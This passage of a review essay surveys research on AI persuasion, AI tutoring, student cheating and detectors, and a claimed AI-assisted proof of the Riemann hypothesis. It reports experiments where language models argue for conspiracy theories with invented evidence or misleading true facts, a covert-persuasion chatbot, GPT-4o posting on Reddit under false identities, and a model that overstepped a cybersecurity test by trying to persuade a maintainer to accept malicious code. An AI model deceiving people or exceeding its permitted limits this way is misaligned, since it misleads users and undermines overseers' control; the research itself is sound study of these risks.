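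In the first experiment, participants tended to prefer the model that misled them. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 for the debunking model) and said it was more collaborative and told them more that they had not heard before. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 after debunking. Costello and colleagues suggest that the debunking model had to challenge a theory people found partly credible, while the misleading one supported their judgement. If so, the effect is related to sycophancy. However, the debunking model has slightly higher ratings in a later analysis that pools all four experiments, and the researchers do not explain the contradiction.

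### Corrections and the accuracy instruction

At the end of the experiment, the researchers told everyone who had talked to a misleading model that it might have lied. These participants then talked to another model, which had the transcript of the first conversation and rebutted the false claims in it. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before they had talked to any AI. The participant who had been almost certain about chemtrails ended with a belief score of 10.

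So people can recover from being misled, but these corrections came under ideal conditions. They arrived within minutes, from a model that had access to the first model's exact claims. Someone misled by a chatbot at home will probably never receive such a correction, and even if one comes, they may already have repeated the claims to others.

The third experiment tested a simple safeguard. The researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments and no longer allowed it to invent evidence. The debunking model was still about as effective, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but the misleading one now raised it by only 4.6 points.

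There were two reasons for this. In 14.8 per cent of the conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, where the model did as it was told, about 64 per cent of the original misleading effect remained, or roughly 7.6 points. The average over all conversations should then be about

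0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points,

which is close to the 4.6 that the researchers measured.

The participants in this experiment were recruited separately and were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. This difference probably doesn't explain the result, because age wasn't reliably linked to how easily people changed their minds, and the debunking effect hardly changed.

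### Misleading people with true facts

The accuracy instruction reduced the share of false claims in the misleading conversations from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent. Belief still rose, which suggests that a model can mislead people without saying much that is false. Similarly, in the second experiment, belief rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of misleading conversations with the most accurate claims, about as much as in the others.

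Psychologists use the term paltering for using true statements to create a false impression. For example, someone arguing for chemtrails could point out that the American military secretly seeded clouds during the Vietnam War, and that scientists have proposed spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Both claims are true, but neither is evidence that the white trails behind airliners are anything other than condensation. A fact-checker who checked each sentence separately would find nothing wrong. Readers have to notice what the argument leaves out, which is difficult if they know little about the subject.

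### Newer models and a refusal

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked to one of four newer models with its normal safeguards. The models again had permission to invent evidence. The table compares three of these models with GPT-4o.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
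| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

These three models changed people's minds more than GPT-4o did, both when arguing for conspiracy theories and when arguing against them. The comparison is rough because the participants were different, but it suggests that models had become better at both informing and misleading people. Claude made far fewer false claims than Gemini or Grok but was at least as good at promoting the theories.

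The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories. When told to argue for one, it tried in only 21.4 per cent of conversations. In 62.5 per cent it argued against the theory instead, and in most of the rest it openly declined. As a result, belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to mislead. Costello and colleagues rightly conclude from this that a highly capable model need not promote conspiracy theories on request. But they tested only GPT-5.2's default behaviour and did not try to get round its refusals, so they did not measure how persuasive it would be for someone who managed to.

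Before and after the conversation, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking changed what people were willing to post much more than the misleading conversations did. After debunking, the share of people willing to post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. After the misleading conversations, the share willing to post in support rose by less than 9 points even with Claude and Grok, and that rise could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public because being wrong can damage their reputation. This should slow the spread of false beliefs, but people can still act on them in private, for example by refusing a vaccine.

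### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on why some models persuade better than others. The researchers had 76,977 people in Britain each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, then compared their opinions with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation. Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more effective than a 200-word message written by the same model. More than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

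Larger models were more persuasive. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the gain from making a model k times as large, measured by the computation used to train it, was about

1.59 × log₁₀(k) points.

Ten times the scale therefore added 1.59 points. Post-training could make a bigger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 3.50 points higher than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believed the two were the same size. By the formula, a model would have to be about 160 times as large to get the same gain from scale alone (10^(3.50/1.59) ≈ 160). This comparison is rough because OpenAI does not publish the size of its models. The newer GPT-4o also scored higher than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both probably much larger.

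The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. In their most successful method, a second model chose, from a dozen or more possible replies, the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. As with written disinformation, a small model could come close to much larger ones.

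Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.43 points in these experiments, although many people worry that AI will tailor its arguments to each person's psychology. Asking the model to present many facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Asking it to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values was less effective than asking for facts and evidence. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points.

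The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62 per cent of the time when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. The averages for all conversations were 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent. A person talking to one of the most persuasive versions would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one for a typical participant.

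It is less clear whether the inaccurate claims themselves persuaded people. The researchers suspected that they were a by-product of making more claims. When they told a large model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, too little for a good test. Costello and colleagues' accuracy instruction changed that share much more and made the misleading model less persuasive. The subject may explain the difference. A political question, such as whether to raise a tax, has plenty of true facts on both sides. A model arguing for a false conspiracy theory has far fewer to choose from, so it loses more persuasiveness when it can't invent evidence.

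People's beliefs about AI may also affect how easily it persuades them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model. Some believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and were more easily persuaded. Many of them saw no point in arguing because they thought an AI's position was fixed. If this also holds for more serious subjects, labelling messages as AI-written would do little to protect readers.

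### Contests with champion debaters and canvassers

None of these studies shows whether models are more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people who did not know if they were talking to a person or a machine. It tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

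The table gives the change in opinion that each group produced on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

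In the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but the improvement in their results could have been due to chance. None of the 275 debaters and members of the public in these contests was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI.

The debaters took a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, the models' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The average number of factual claims in the models' conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

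This is good evidence that the models won because they could say more, rather than because they had special insight into people. It does not conclusively show that the facts themselves persuaded people, because the limit also made the replies slower and shorter. Accuracy seemed to matter little to the listeners. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

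In the last contest, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. A fraudulent charity could use the same skill to raise money.

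People may treat a small bonus from a study differently from their own savings. The canvassers were also at a disadvantage because they normally meet people in person and could not use their voice or appearance.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder small enough that it could be due to chance. People who had talked to Claude about Save the Children were no longer noticeably more generous.

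### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, people had agreed to discuss a particular subject with a persuader. A company trying to influence its users would have to do it while they asked about other things, such as holidays or spreadsheets. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to reproduce that situation. They built a chatbot with web search and other familiar features, and 3,160 registered voters from three American states used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

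The subject was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The researchers chose it because few people have firm views on it and it can come up in conversations about work or money. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

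The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions vary), about ten times as much as the 0.034 from eight weeks of covert argument. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted 21 per cent of votes and the covert argument 1 per cent.

One reason was that participants had little exposure to the hidden arguments. After five weeks, the arguments had reached only a third of the people they were meant for. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news summary and put suggested questions about money on the home screen. Even so, 40 per cent of the people with the persuasive chatbot never heard about basic income from it. The subject came up in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations, although the researchers paid them to use the chatbot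 at least ten times a week.

Exposure explains only part of the gap. The covert instructions increased the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. The effect on those people can be estimated by dividing the overall effect by that share:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

If everyone had been exposed, the effect would have roughly doubled, but only to about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Velez and colleagues also found that people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to argue heard more than twice as many arguments, but their views changed no more than other people's.

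The covert arguments were weak. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that mentioned basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. That fits the finding that chatbots persuade by supplying a lot of information. Timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while the effect of the covert arguments had often had weeks to fade. The difference might have been much smaller if they had asked everyone again a few months later.

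Participants with the persuasive chatbot were a little more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and a little less willing to recommend it to a friend. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would risk losing customers if its chatbot tried harder to persuade them. This is reasonable, but during the experiment these participants did not use the chatbot noticeably less or trust it less. If people keep using a slightly biased chatbot because it is good at other things, its maker would have little reason to make it less biased.

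The researchers also deliberately gave the model restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade. A determined company could do more, or continue for years. But opinions on abortion or immigration would probably be harder to shift than those on basic income. Even a tiny effect could matter in a close election if a chatbot had many millions of users.

### The dispute over real-world persuasion

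Researchers disagree about how much the laboratory results matter outside the laboratory. Sceptics argue mainly that attention is scarce. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points to an American campaign in which a chatbot texted voters and only 1.7 per cent replied. Even if the chatbot had moved everyone who replied by 13 points, as in the contests with debaters, the average shift among all the voters it contacted would have been about 0.2 points. Tadepalli adds that only 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, though the persuasive conversations in the laboratory typically lasted only 14 minutes.

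Reaching people also costs money, which reduces the advantage of cheap text. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. For the same budget, a campaign could persuade between a third more people and about twice as many, which would be useful to any campaign but would not transform politics.

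Some of the sceptics' other evidence is weaker. Tadepalli notes that Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated advertising in the 2026 midterms and then underperformed the polls. Too many things affect an election for this to be strong evidence about AI, and advertisements don't converse with voters as chatbots do. Tadepalli also notes that none of the five covert campaigns in OpenAI's first report on the subject, from 2024, gained a real audience, but OpenAI has since described more successful ones.

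Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, takes a position in between. Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, defines persuasion broadly enough to include building relationships and attracting attention, and guesses that current models are better at it than an average person but worse than an average professional. Linch gives more weight to the weak effects in the real world than to the experiments, but also suggests that experiments can underestimate models, because ethical rules prevent researchers from letting them do everything a manipulator would.

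Researchers in Zurich ran an experiment on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. Without telling the forum's users, they had GPT-4o post under invented identities. Its accounts did better than about 98 per cent of human users. GPT-4o had beaten only about 78 per cent in an OpenAI test, where paid raters judged the quality of written arguments in the style of the same forum. The Reddit posts also included false claims about who was writing, in one case that the writer was a rape victim. The two scores measure different things, so these false claims may not account for the difference. The experiment shows that a model can change minds outside a laboratory, but only among people who had come to the forum to hear opposing arguments.

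The sceptics are probably right that a better persuader does not automatically get a larger audience. Their argument is less reassuring when the persuader needs to convince only one particular person, especially someone whose job is to read messages from strangers. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes how a model went beyond what was allowed in one of the institute's cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026. The model tried to persuade the person in charge of an open-source software project to accept malicious code.

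## AI tutors: learning gains, learning losses and cheating

Chatbots persuade people largely by giving them a lot of information quickly. A tutor also needs to explain things, but a student who can get every answer immediately may never learn to work answers out alone. AI help can therefore raise a student's homework marks but lower their exam marks.

### The Turkish trial

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. A second group used GPT Tutor, the same model instructed to give hints instead of answers. The rest had only traditional resources such as textbooks. The students then took a test without AI.

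KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with plain GPT-4 solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but their test scores were 17 per cent lower. Students with the hint version solved 127 per cent more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI.

Practice scores were therefore a poor measure of learning in both AI groups. Hints prevented the loss, but even a huge improvement in practice scores brought no extra marks.

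Bastani and colleagues think that students used plain GPT-4 as a "crutch". To solve an equation alone, a student has to remember a method, try it, notice if it fails and work out why, and people learn mathematics in large part through that effort. A chatbot that supplies the whole solution lets the student skip it, and the copied answer looks just as good in an exercise book as one the student worked out. A hint leaves some of the work to the student. For example, a student told to factorise next still has to do the factorising.

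Students are more tempted to copy answers from a more capable model. GPT-4 alone got only about half of the trial's problems right, and its errors usually came from using a wrong method, so students had some reason to check its work. If a model is nearly always right, checking seems pointless, and a student can complete every assignment without understanding any of it.

However, greater accuracy might also reduce the harm. GPT Tutor's instructions included the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, so it differed from plain GPT-4 in accuracy as well as in giving hints. The trial didn't separate the effects of these two differences. It also used only one model, so it didn't directly test whether better answers lead to less learning, though that is a reasonable inference from the result.

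*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a statistical summary of earlier studies, found no significant difference between model versions, perhaps because the older models could already handle most of the tasks. Such summaries are weak evidence, though. In *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, Barshay (2026) describes an audit that found serious flaws in summaries of research on AI in education.

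### When unrestricted access helped

Two experiments with university students are harder to reconcile with the crutch explanation. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 students prepared for an exam with a financial incentive. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use the tutor freely scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who first had to read the material on their own, though one would expect them to score lower if early help made students lazy.

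Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, asked undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with or without ordinary AI tools. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a knowledge test they took without help, and the gain was still there a week later. Their essays, which were meant to measure more advanced skills, changed little in quality.

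The kind of learning may explain why these results differ from those in Turkey. A student who reads a fact in a chatbot's answer may remember it, but reading the solution to an equation is a poorer substitute for solving one. The students in Fischer and colleagues' experiment also knew they would soon take an exam, so they had less reason to use the tutor just to finish a task.

### Three trials in ordinary courses

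Three trials published in 2026 tested AI tutors in real courses over weeks or years: Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini*, which Google DeepMind announced in June; Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away*, from August; and Liu, Sweet and colleagues' *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, from October.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
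|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | Low-scoring students in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Tutor | Google's Gemini in its Guided Learning mode | Khan Academy exercises with the AI tutor Khanmigo | GPT-4o assistant on the course website |
| Setting | Half of mathematics lessons, led by a teacher | Daily remedial mathematics sessions | Optional, in many subjects |
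| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Use | About 15 hours on average | Typical student sent messages on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 |

A student in the middle of the group would rise to about the 60th percentile with a gain of 0.26 standard deviations and fall to about the 36th with a loss of 0.37.

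In the Sierra Leone study, teachers introduced each lesson, wrote the questions that started the conversations with Gemini, had students work with it in pairs, and then led a class discussion. Students sought direct answers in only 5.0 per cent of conversations, and only 2.1 per cent of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

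Students who started with higher mathematics scores gained more. The effect rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation increase in starting score, which implies a gain of about 0.45 for a student one standard deviation above average and only about 0.06 for a student one standard deviation below.

Google and Fab AI equate the average gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress in low- and middle-income countries. This implies that students there normally gain only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year, so the comparison makes a moderate improvement seem enormous. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. The comparison classes had lessons of the same length and teachers with the same training, but not the tablets, the pair work with Gemini or the new lesson plan. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of these changes,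 and Google acknowledges that the teachers were as essential as the software.

**Tennessee.** Khanmigo asks guiding questions instead of giving answers, much like the hint version in Turkey. Nearly every student tried it, but the typical student asked it for help in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5 per cent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but students did not use it noticeably more.

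Oreopoulos and Low found gains similar to those from Khan Academy's exercises without AI, so the practice probably mattered more than the tutor. Most of the comparison classes also used other practice software, which made a large difference between the groups less likely. The programme may still be good value, because it cost about $15 per student a year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars for a gain of around 0.3 standard deviations.

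Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way". LA School Report describes two other school districts where use was even lower. Students averaged about two minutes a week with an AI tutor in one district and about five in the other, when they were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions.

In Maryland, Liu and colleagues randomly gave half of 30 instructors an AI assistant that drew on their course materials. The 0.37 loss in grades comes from comparing sections of the same course. Across all courses the loss was 0.29, which could more easily be due to chance. Students with access also took part less in online activities such as quizzes and discussions, by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for others. About 74 per cent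 of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7 per cent were for feedback on the student's own work.

These results would fit the crutch explanation well, except that hardly anyone used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that about 40 per cent of those who did use it had only one session. If the whole effect came from these users, their average loss would have to be about

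0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations,

enough to move a student from the middle of the class almost to the bottom. That is hard to believe of a tool that many of them opened once.

The assistant might have affected everyone else indirectly, for example if students took its arrival as permission to use ChatGPT for coursework. The instructors with the assistant may also have happened to grade more strictly or run their courses differently, which is a real risk with only 30 of them. The trial is good evidence that offering an assistant did not improve grades, but weak evidence that using one lowered them.

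### Why the results differ

The studies differ most obviously in who decided that students would use the tutor. In Sierra Leone, teachers made it part of the lesson. In Tennessee, students had to practise but could ignore the tutor. At Maryland, students did not have to use the assistant at all, and most did not. The tutors' instructions also differed. Gemini and Khanmigo mostly guided students towards an answer, while only two of the Maryland instructors had their assistant set to do this at the end of the semester.

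The alternatives available to students also mattered. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so an explanation from Gemini may have been a large improvement there. Tennessee's comparison students were in small groups with a teacher, and Maryland's undergraduates could use any chatbot. Finally, the first two trials used common tests, while Maryland's used course grades, which depend on the instructor and include coursework.

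Differences between the models could have contributed, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro were newer than GPT-4o. But a better model could have done little to help students who did not talk to it. When people want tutoring, current models can be very good at it. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor before a test of questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. It found equivalent gains with the AI and human tutors.

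*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the teacher's involvement matters. Instructors of 55 classes, mostly in applied mathematics and data analysis, designed their own uses of AI, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait at least a term. Instructors built practice tutors, role-playing exercises and coaches that answered a question with another question. Most required students to attempt a problem before seeing the answer. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu worked on both this trial and the Turkish one.

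Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), while attendance and other measures of engagement did not detectably change. The researchers excluded classes in which students could have used AI during the exam. They had not planned this rule in advance, but it is sensible for measuring what students know. They also excluded two classes from the main analysis because the instructors had not properly carried out their plans, so the result describes AI that a teacher managed to build and introduce. The trial was too small to show which designs worked best.

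The evidence as a whole is still thin. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that a Stanford review in November 2026 found only 52 studies among 1,686 papers that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work, but neither use helped consistently. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Stanford AI Hub for Education, 2026) notes that the hub's March review had found only 20 such studies, none of them on student-facing AI in American schools. The November review added five studies on that topic.

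### Wrong explanations

Students are poorly equipped to spot a tutor's mistakes because they don't yet know the material well. A model that tends to agree with its user may also confirm a student's wrong answer. Tutor errors were a serious problem in 2023, when GPT-4 made errors in about half of the Turkish problems and explained its wrong methods as fluently as its right ones.

Newer tutors make fewer such errors. Oreopoulos and Low describe a 2025 trial at five British secondary schools in which a Google model wrote messages to students and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. The human tutors approved about three quarters of the drafts with almost no changes, and students did at least as well as those with human tutors alone. The tutors could also reject a draft for its tone or for giving away too much, so a rejected draft may not have contained an error. But a school that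 removes the human checker to save money can't assume the explanations will be as good.

Accuracy also remained a problem for some teachers in Li and colleagues' trial. One instructor never released a planned tutor because its answers were not accurate enough and there was no time to improve them. Of the 1,157 students who suggested improvements to their AI tools, 10.5 per cent wanted more accurate answers. Nobody has measured how often students in everyday use get a wrong explanation from an AI tutor and believe it.

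### Essays and homework written by AI

Students can also hand in a model's work as their own. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, surveyed 1,041 undergraduates for its *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*. Of these, 88 per cent said they had used AI in some way for assessed work, but only 18 per cent said they had put AI-written text directly into it. Both figures are self-reported, and the second is probably too low because many universities count this as cheating.

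Grades provide evidence that does not depend on students admitting to cheating. Hausman and colleagues' *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) covers about 36,000 students in Israel. It compares the same students' marks in courses that relied mainly on take-home work and in other courses, before and after ChatGPT appeared. AI raised average marks in the take-home courses by about 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100.

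The average gain can be much smaller than the gain for students who cheat. If one student in ten had AI do the work and nobody else's marks changed, an average rise of 1 point would mean a rise of 10 points for each student who used AI. The method also can't separate cheating from legitimate help, though Hausman and colleagues think AI mostly replaced students' effort. Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026), a newsletter that Claude compiles and a person reviews, mentions two other large studies, one of 26,811 students and one of 500,000 grades at Berkeley. Both found a gap between homework scores and exam results in courses where students could use AI.

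Exam markers rarely notice answers written by AI. For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues submitted GPT-4's answers to unsupervised psychology exams at the University of Reading under the names of 33 invented students. The markers, who did not know about the experiment, failed to flag 94 per cent of the answers. GPT-4's answers also typically got higher marks than those of real students. Greater ability increased the potential for harm here, because students have little reason to submit AI answers that would get poor marks.

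### Detectors and false accusations

Many universities have turned to software that estimates whether a model wrote a text. Its usefulness depends on how many honest students it accuses. If a share s of essays is AI-written, the detector catches a share d of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

share of accused students who are innocent = f(1 − s) ÷ [f(1 − s) + ds]

OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 that caught 26 per cent of AI-written text in the company's tests and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. If 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, the detector would catch 26 of them and wrongly flag 81 others, so about three quarters of the flagged essays would be by honest students. OpenAI withdrew the detector six months later because of its low accuracy.

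These errors affect some students more than others. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of them, but almost none of a set of essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors measured how predictable a text was to a language model, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. When the researchers used ChatGPT to vary the wording of the TOEFL essays, false alarms fell to about 12 per cent, so an honest student could have avoided an accusation by using AI.

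Detectors have since improved greatly. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial one, Pangram, almost never flagged human writing or missed AI writing in passages of medium or greater length. But the test texts were of kinds such as reviews and news articles, not student essays that mix a person's writing with a model's. Even at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, a university that checked 100,000 honest essays a year would accuse 100 students. Columbia University reports a fast-growing market for tools that help students evade detection.

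A detector's score can be a reason to talk to a student, but it is poor proof of cheating because the student can't disprove it. Drafts or a short conversation about the essay are better evidence. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, a 2024 study of how well models could answer university coursework, recommends supervised exams where the aim is to memorise facts. It recommends designing other, unsupervised work on the assumption that students will use AI. Supervision prevents more cheating than detection does, but supervised exams can't easily replace long essays or research projects. Having a model mark the work would save teachers time, but it might also mark down students for their dialect.

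### The bans in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026 New York City announced a ban on generative AI for students up to the eighth grade. The ban covers nearly 600,000 students, about two thirds of the city's enrolment (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*), and lasts for one school year (News 12, 2026, *New York City schools ban student use of generative AI*). Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of all ages in the same week.

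The Los Angeles and New York school districts had both restricted ChatGPT before they imposed their AI moratoriums. Los Angeles banned it in December 2022, and New York blocked it on school devices and networks a month later (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules.

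The main argument for a ban is that schools would otherwise be experimenting on children with little evidence. The Turkish trial showed that an ordinary chatbot can reduce learning, and younger students may be even less able to resist an easy answer. Schools also seem to lose little by waiting. Practice software without AI could have given Tennessee's students most of what they gained, and a district can lift a moratorium if better evidence appears.

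The strongest objection to banning AI in schools is that students can still use chatbots at home. They are most likely to copy answers when they do homework unsupervised, and a school that bans AI has fewer chances to teach them to use it better. A ban also stops teachers from trying the kind of structured lessons that worked in Sierra Leone. Students whose parents can help them use AI well may gain an advantage.

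The evidence for keeping open-ended chatbots away from young students' exercises is stronger than the evidence for banning every kind of AI tutor. But the successful trials depended on teachers who had training, time and technical help, and a district that can't provide these may get results closer to Tennessee's. A one-year ban won't settle the matter by itself, because if all of a city's younger students lose access at once, researchers will have no similar group with a tutor for comparison.

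## Scientific research: new proofs, invented references and a flood of papers

Research is harder to check than students' knowledge, which a university can test with a supervised exam. The effort required also varies widely between subjects. A computer can confirm even a very long mathematical proof in about a day if the proof is written in a form it can process, while a claimed link between diet and depression may take another team months to test. Language models now produce both kinds of work quickly, so their effect on science depends largely on whether anyone has the time and resources to check the results.

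### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other points have a real part of exactly 1/2. Their positions determine how irregularly the prime numbers occur. If the hypothesis is true, then for any x of at least 2,657 a standard formula gives the number of primes up to x with an error of less than

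√x · ln(x) ÷ 8π

For x equal to a trillion, the error is at most about 1.1 million, in a total of 37.6 billion primes.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026. In August, Claude had tried and failed to settle the hypothesis but found a related result in the process. Anthropic reported that Claude recommended having a human number theorist check that result, and Alpöge was one of the two mathematicians who did.

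In the November work, Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge publicly said he had discovered the proof "working with Claude". These remarks are too general to show which of the main ideas came from Alpöge and which came from Claude.

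### How a computer checked the proof

Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and that almost all are wrong. Alpöge published only a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, every step of a proof must follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results. A small program called the kernel checks each step, and the result doesn't depend on whether the author is a famous mathematician or a machine that makes things up.

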